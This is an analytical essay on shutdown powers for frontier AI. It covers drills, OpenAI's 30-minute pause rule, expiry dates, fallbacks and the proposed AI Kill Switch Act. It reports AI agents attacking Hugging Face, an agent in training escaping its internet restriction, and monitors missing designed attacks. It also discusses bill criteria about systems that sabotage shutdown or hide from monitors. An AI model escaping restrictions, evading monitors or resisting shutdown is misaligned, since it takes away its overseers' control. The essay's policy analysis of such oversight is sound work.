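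In January 2016, new circuit breakers on China's exchanges closed the market on two of their first four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. The regulator then suspended the mechanism. A technical test would have shown that the exchanges could stop trading, but not how investors would behave when they expected a halt.

Drills can also mislead if staff know the date, because they practise the procedure but not the decision to begin it. Airport security agencies avoid this by projecting images of fake weapons into real X-ray scans, so that screeners never know when a test is coming. Some tests are dangerous too. Operators at Chernobyl were testing an emergency source of electricity when the reactor exploded in 1986.

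### Shutdown exercises for AI

Governments have begun to ask for similar checks on AI. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, and to check regularly that it works, according to Stan's (2026) *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Earlier exercises dealt with somewhat different emergencies. In June 2024, for example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, brought together more than 50 experts to talk through an attack on an AI system, but the exercise didn't require anyone to switch off a model that customers were using.

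OpenAI has had more practice with real stops. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it halted frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how engineers then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. These pauses gave staff experience of both stopping and restarting, but only after an attack on another company.

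Anthropic paused some work without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

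In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The estimated effect is small because a company can continue much of its other research while a large training run is delayed, and its competitors do not have to delay theirs.

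The delay may have been worth more as practice. Anthropic's managers had to turn down a commercial advantage, and its staff had to reorganize their work around the decision. Because nothing had gone wrong, the public is also less likely to see the next pause as an admission of disaster. But Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure, not a drill, and Anthropic chose the timing itself. Postponing a model that does not exist yet is also much easier than withdrawing one that hospitals use. A closer test would be for Anthropic to withdraw a model from 1 percent of its business customers for an hour, with notice, and see whether their fallbacks worked.

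### When doing nothing stops the system

Someone who is reluctant to use a stop power can let the activity continue by doing nothing. One remedy is to reverse the default, so that the activity stops unless somebody decides to continue it.

The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament then gave legal force to military discipline through Mutiny Acts that lasted about a year at a time. If Parliament did not renew them, officers would lose their authority to punish desertion and mutiny under military law. The Crown therefore had to summon Parliament regularly, and members could withhold consent without taking the harder step of voting to disband the army. Britain has kept a looser version, in which Parliament passes an Armed Forces Act every five years and approves an order in each of the years between to continue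 the existing one.

An expiry date requires someone to decide whether to renew a power, but renewal can easily become a formality. By the nineteenth century, Britain depended too much on its army for Parliament to seriously consider letting its legal authority lapse. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later.

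The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a technical stop power for AI in 2024. According to Axios, AI chips would need a valid authorization to run, and an AI system would lose its computing power without one. Engineers would have to protect the chips against determined attempts to bypass the restriction, and the countries that have advanced chips would have to coordinate. A fault in the authorization system could also switch off computers that nobody wanted to stop.

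An expiry date on a stop order has the opposite effect. If a government orders a developer to withdraw a model for 30 days and then does nothing, the developer can release it again. This protects the developer from a forgotten or abusive order, whereas an expiry date on permission to run a system protects the public from a regulator who never acts. A law could sensibly include both, but its drafters would have to decide which of these two problems worries them more.

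### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a default response to suspicious behaviour by its models during research. AI monitors look for signs of unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they send an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

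Toyota's factories have long used a similar rule. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they have not solved the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. The worker does not have to prove that the problem justifies stopping the line.

The default matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose one alert in 50 is genuine, ignoring a genuine one does 100 units of harm, and a needless pause does 1. Ignoring an unclear alert then does 2 units of expected harm, while pausing does at most 1. Under the ordinary default, responders might wait for proof and let the agent continue, but OpenAI's rule requires them to pause it. However, because 98 percent of the alerts in this example are false, responders may get into the habit of dismissing them.

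OpenAI applies the monitoring to training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and to all tool use by its Astra models. It estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for this work by roughly 20 percent. According to Axios, OpenAI said the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

The rule failed on 20 September. Stan reports that an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first succeeded, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the rule allows for ruling out a false alarm. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and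 tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

The monitoring therefore worked much better than the stop. Staff may have relied on the automatic mechanism without checking whether it had worked, although OpenAI's timeline does not establish this. Automation removes one source of hesitation but gives people a new reason to assume that a person or the system has already acted.

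OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a later, central system for stopping research work. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, though this excludes the time taken to decide. It also stops models if it fails itself. The same principle has been used since the nineteenth century in railway air brakes, which come on when the pipe that controls them loses pressure. It is easier to apply to research than to a public service, because a fault in Control Room delays only OpenAI's own experiments, while a similar fault in a public service could cut off a hospital.

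Axios reports that OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Their value would depend on how well the monitors work. Anthropic's report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which it ran 40 simulated attacks past its own monitor ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The system tested is an older one, and researchers had designed the attacks to be hard to detect, but the results still show why no default can help if nobody receives an alert.

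### Published criteria and written findings

Published criteria for a stop address two problems. The holder may hesitate because nobody has settled what justifies a stop, and other people may refuse to cooperate because they suspect a bad motive. The criteria also make the holder less likely to punish someone who stayed within the limits, which strengthens deterrence.

After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposed criteria for American orders against AI models. Under the proposal, the government would publish which capabilities trigger a review, what separates a repairable fault from a national emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would examine the model, and the Commerce Department could restrict it only after a written finding from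 the center.

To issue an emergency order against a widely used product, the government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. The commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The Scotland Act 1998 requires UK ministers to give reasons when they block a Scottish bill. When Alister Jack blocked the gender recognition bill in 2023, his reasons did not persuade the Scottish government, but they allowed a court to settle the legal question within a year.

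Under the Atlantic Council's plan, Congress would have seen the government's evidence in June within two days. In fact, four members were still asking for it six days later. The plan's expiry date would have mattered less, because the government lifted the order after 18 days. The Atlantic Council thinks the date would still have kept the order from being used indefinitely as a bargaining chip. That is plausible, since each side would have known when the government's legal advantage would end.

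Requiring a finding of "ongoing" harm seems too strict. The government feared what attackers might do with Fable 5, not what they were already doing. A law that made officials wait for broad harm would prevent them from stopping a model that had just learned to design a dangerous virus. A credible risk of severe and imminent harm would be a better test, though officials could stretch it more easily.

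Another drawback of criteria is that drafters cannot foresee every danger, for the same reason that Grossman and Hart's publisher and printer could not write a complete contract. And if everyone can see that a model has met clear, published criteria and the regulator still does nothing, people will lose faith in the power much faster than if the criteria had been vague. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information that can lead to an order against them, so it would not base the thresholds for review on what companies volunteer.

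### Fallbacks

A fallback reduces dependence on a system that may need to be stopped. In one of the best-known examples, Netflix engineers wrote a program around 2010 called Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours. These regular small stops forced engineers to design services that could survive the loss of any server, so the services did not come to depend on any one machine.

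But as Sourbut warned, this kind of robustness also makes a service harder to stop deliberately. Engineers therefore need to make the service robust without making any particular AI model impossible to remove. A bank, for instance, could practise moving its customer service from one company's model to another's, or to human staff.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) presents a three-level right to override software that controls traffic lights, heating and electricity. An engineer on duty can stop the software for up to four hours, a city official for up to 72 hours, and a board that includes residents for up to 30 days. Each stop moves the service to a fallback that engineers have already tested. Traffic lights, for example, return to a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. The people involved also hold regular drills.

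Mushkani tested the design in simulations with invented data:

| Service | Software in charge | After an override | What the change cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Median pedestrian wait of 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | 6 more seconds of average delay for vehicles |
| Heating in a community centre | 2 hours of discomfort for older visitors | None | 77 kilowatt-hours of energy |
| Electricity cuts | Protected customers lost power at 5.61 times the rate of others | 0.69 times the rate | Larger cuts for other customers |

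The simulations had favourable conditions. The fallback for electricity shares power cuts according to a fairness limit, and Mushkani measured success by how fairly it shared them, so an improvement was almost certain. The total shortage stayed at 76.5 megawatt-hours. The results show that the alternative to a clever system need not be blackouts or gridlock, but not that a city could switch over safely on a bad day or that officials would dare to order it.

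A fallback also decays as staff who once did the work by hand leave or forget how, and as the old software stops working with newer equipment.

### Secure tenure and clauses against waiver

Kerr hid his intentions in 1975 because Whitlam could have had him removed. A holder with a secure job can safely give a warning, which makes the power more useful as a deterrent and fairer to the other side. Judith Guichon had that security in British Columbia in 2017, because the premier whose request she refused could not remove her.

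The Act of Settlement of 1701 gave English judges similar protection. The monarch could no longer dismiss them at will, only for misconduct or at the request of both houses of Parliament. Parliament has removed a judge in this way only once, in 1830, when it dismissed Sir Jonah Barrington, a judge in Ireland, for taking money from his court.

The law does not always protect the holder in time. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in American government departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that a statute requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors. Secure tenure also does not prevent the kind of isolation that Kerr suffered, and a holder who is hard to remove can misuse the power with little risk.

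Engineers at companies face the same problem. Someone who stops a profitable model over what turns out to be a false alarm may worry about their career. A rule like OpenAI's helps because an engineer who pauses the model is following company instructions, while one who lets it run has to justify that decision.

Many contracts include a clause to keep unused powers valid. It states that a party who does not enforce a right, or delays enforcing it, has not given it up. OpenAI's terms of use include such a clause. If a company ignores a customer's minor violations for a year, the clause makes it harder for the customer to argue that the company can no longer close the account.

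Such clauses have limits even in contract law. The telephone company Tele2 agreed to sell phone cards through the British Post Office and to provide a yearly letter of guarantee from its parent company. When Tele2 missed the deadline for the letter, the Post Office carried on with the contract for almost a year before trying to end it. The contract said that delay was not a waiver, but in 2009 the Court of Appeal held that the Post Office had chosen to continue and could not use the clause to undo that choice.

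A legislature could write a similar clause for a stop power, declaring that disuse does not narrow it. This would answer the argument Byers made in 1975, that rare use cast doubt on the power to force an election. But it would not train the holder, build a fallback or persuade anyone that the holder will act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that uses several of these devices. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require developers of large commercial AI systems to keep the ability to stop them, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and to the June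 order, for which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law".

The bill covers systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power. Developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The table compares the rest of the bill with the other devices.

| Device | What the bill contains | What it omits |
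|---|---|---|
| Graduated measures | Orders must be proportionate; the Secretary must consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system | A duty to provide the milder steps |
| Practice | Inspectors check compliance after an order | Drills or tests before an order |
| Defaults and expiry | An order stays in force while the company appeals | An end date for orders |
| Criteria and findings | A list of incidents that justify an order; a report to Congress | A deadline for the report |
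| Fallbacks | The Secretary must consider requiring a switch to a backup or an older version | A duty to provide one |
| Secure tenure | Nothing | Protection for the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will |
| Clause against waiver | Nothing | A statement that disuse does not narrow the power |

The bill's most serious omission is drills. A developer could build a shutdown mechanism, describe it to the government and discover only when the first order arrives that it does not work. OpenAI learned in September that an automatic stop can fail even when staff have recently reviewed their safeguards. Under the bill, a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a company that tests its equipment and repairs what it finds, but it gives companies little reason to look for defects. The Secretary would have to publish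 voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, and could recommend drills in them.

The government could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least 100 million dollars in damage.
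- The system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. If officials interpret the list narrowly, they may go years without an occasion to use the power. Because the bill's own terms would cause this disuse, it would give little reason to doubt the government's willingness to act. But officials would get no practice, and businesses would grow more dependent on the systems in the meantime. The bill's drafters seem to have worried more about overuse of the power than about officials losing the ability to use it.

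The fourth kind of incident is worded so broadly that the list leaves officials more discretion than it appears to. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong files has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Officials who wanted to stop a model could probably find an incident like this, while officials reluctant to use the power could wait for a catastrophe.

The bill also probably would not have covered either of the events that inspired it. The jailbreak of Fable 5 killed nobody and caused no known damage of that size, and researchers found it by testing the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's own tests. The government could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing,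 as taking place in a controlled environment. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of the models involved was unreleased, and the bill applies only to technology that a company makes available to others.

The bill has a similar gap for new models. It covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exclude a model in the year of its release, because the model earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government ordered restrictions on it. The Secretary could fix this, since the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after.

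A company that objected to an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force suits an emergency, because a dangerous system could do great harm while the company contested it. But without an expiry date, a mistaken order could last until the Secretary or a court ended it. Combining the bill's immediate effect with the Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would deal with both problems.

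The penalties may not be large enough for the biggest companies. Disobeying an order could cost up to 20 million dollars a day, and other violations up to 2 million. A company that barely qualifies earns about 1.4 million dollars a day from its technology, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. A company that earns 200 million dollars a day would lose at most a tenth of its revenue, and it might rationally pay and keep the model running. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

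Incident reports could come too late to help. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, but OpenAI's September incident ended about two and a half hours after the alert. The government would have to rely on its own monitoring, news reports or a company's earlier cooperation to learn of an emergency in time to intervene.

### Objections to the bill

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that a compulsory kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will exploit. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The comparison is not close, as the article partly concedes. The chip exposed private messages, while a kill switch could make a service unavailable. Under the bill, the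 government would also have to order the company to act rather than use a switch of its own, and companies that run models on their own servers can already turn them off.

The worry about security is still reasonable. A company that once needed many separate steps to stop a model might build a single control that stops everything, and an attacker who gained access could cause a national outage. A control that stops models when it fails, as OpenAI's does, would be especially attractive to an attacker who only wanted disruption. Developers could reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, though this would slow down a necessary one.

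CyberScoop's article also warns of collateral damage as banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents the most extreme form of this fear. The bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules about what developers must be able to do. It does not explicitly require the Secretary to consider that risk again before ordering a shutdown, although an order that blacked out a city might not be proportionate. The risk is a strong argument for compulsory fallbacks but a weaker one against having any stop power, because infrastructure that cannot survive a deliberate shutdown cannot survive an accidental one either.

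Foreign customers have a different reason to worry. CyberScoop's article asks why any government would rely on American agents that Washington could switch off, and notes that Europe is already trying to reduce its dependence on American technology. The June order supports this objection because it explicitly targeted foreign users, though the government did not need the bill to do that. A law with conditions and a right of appeal might reassure foreign customers more than the improvised use of export controls, provided that officials could no longer fall back on those controls, but the bill does not prevent them from doing so.

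Critics also fear abuse. CyberScoop's article objects that CISA would have too much discretion to decide what counts as a dangerous system, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The bill answers the first question better than the other two by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But all three serve at the president's pleasure, so the consultation would do little to protect a company the president wanted to punish.

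Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down, and that he would prefer compulsory monitoring, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). OpenAI lacked such monitoring in July and did not know what its agents were doing. In September it had an alert within minutes but still needed two and a half hours to stop one training run. A shutdown can therefore fail even when the agent does not resist it, so there is a case for requiring both monitoring and a reliable way to shut systems down.

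Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter quoted by Lieu's office, makes the simpler argument that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. That ability may be hard to achieve, because large models run in many data centres at once and a developer may not control all of them, as Stan notes.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His position was improving, since House Democrats had elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and their party would control both houses in the new Congress. But before the election Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. A milder Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button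 Act, would require a shutdown mechanism but leave the decision to use it with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.
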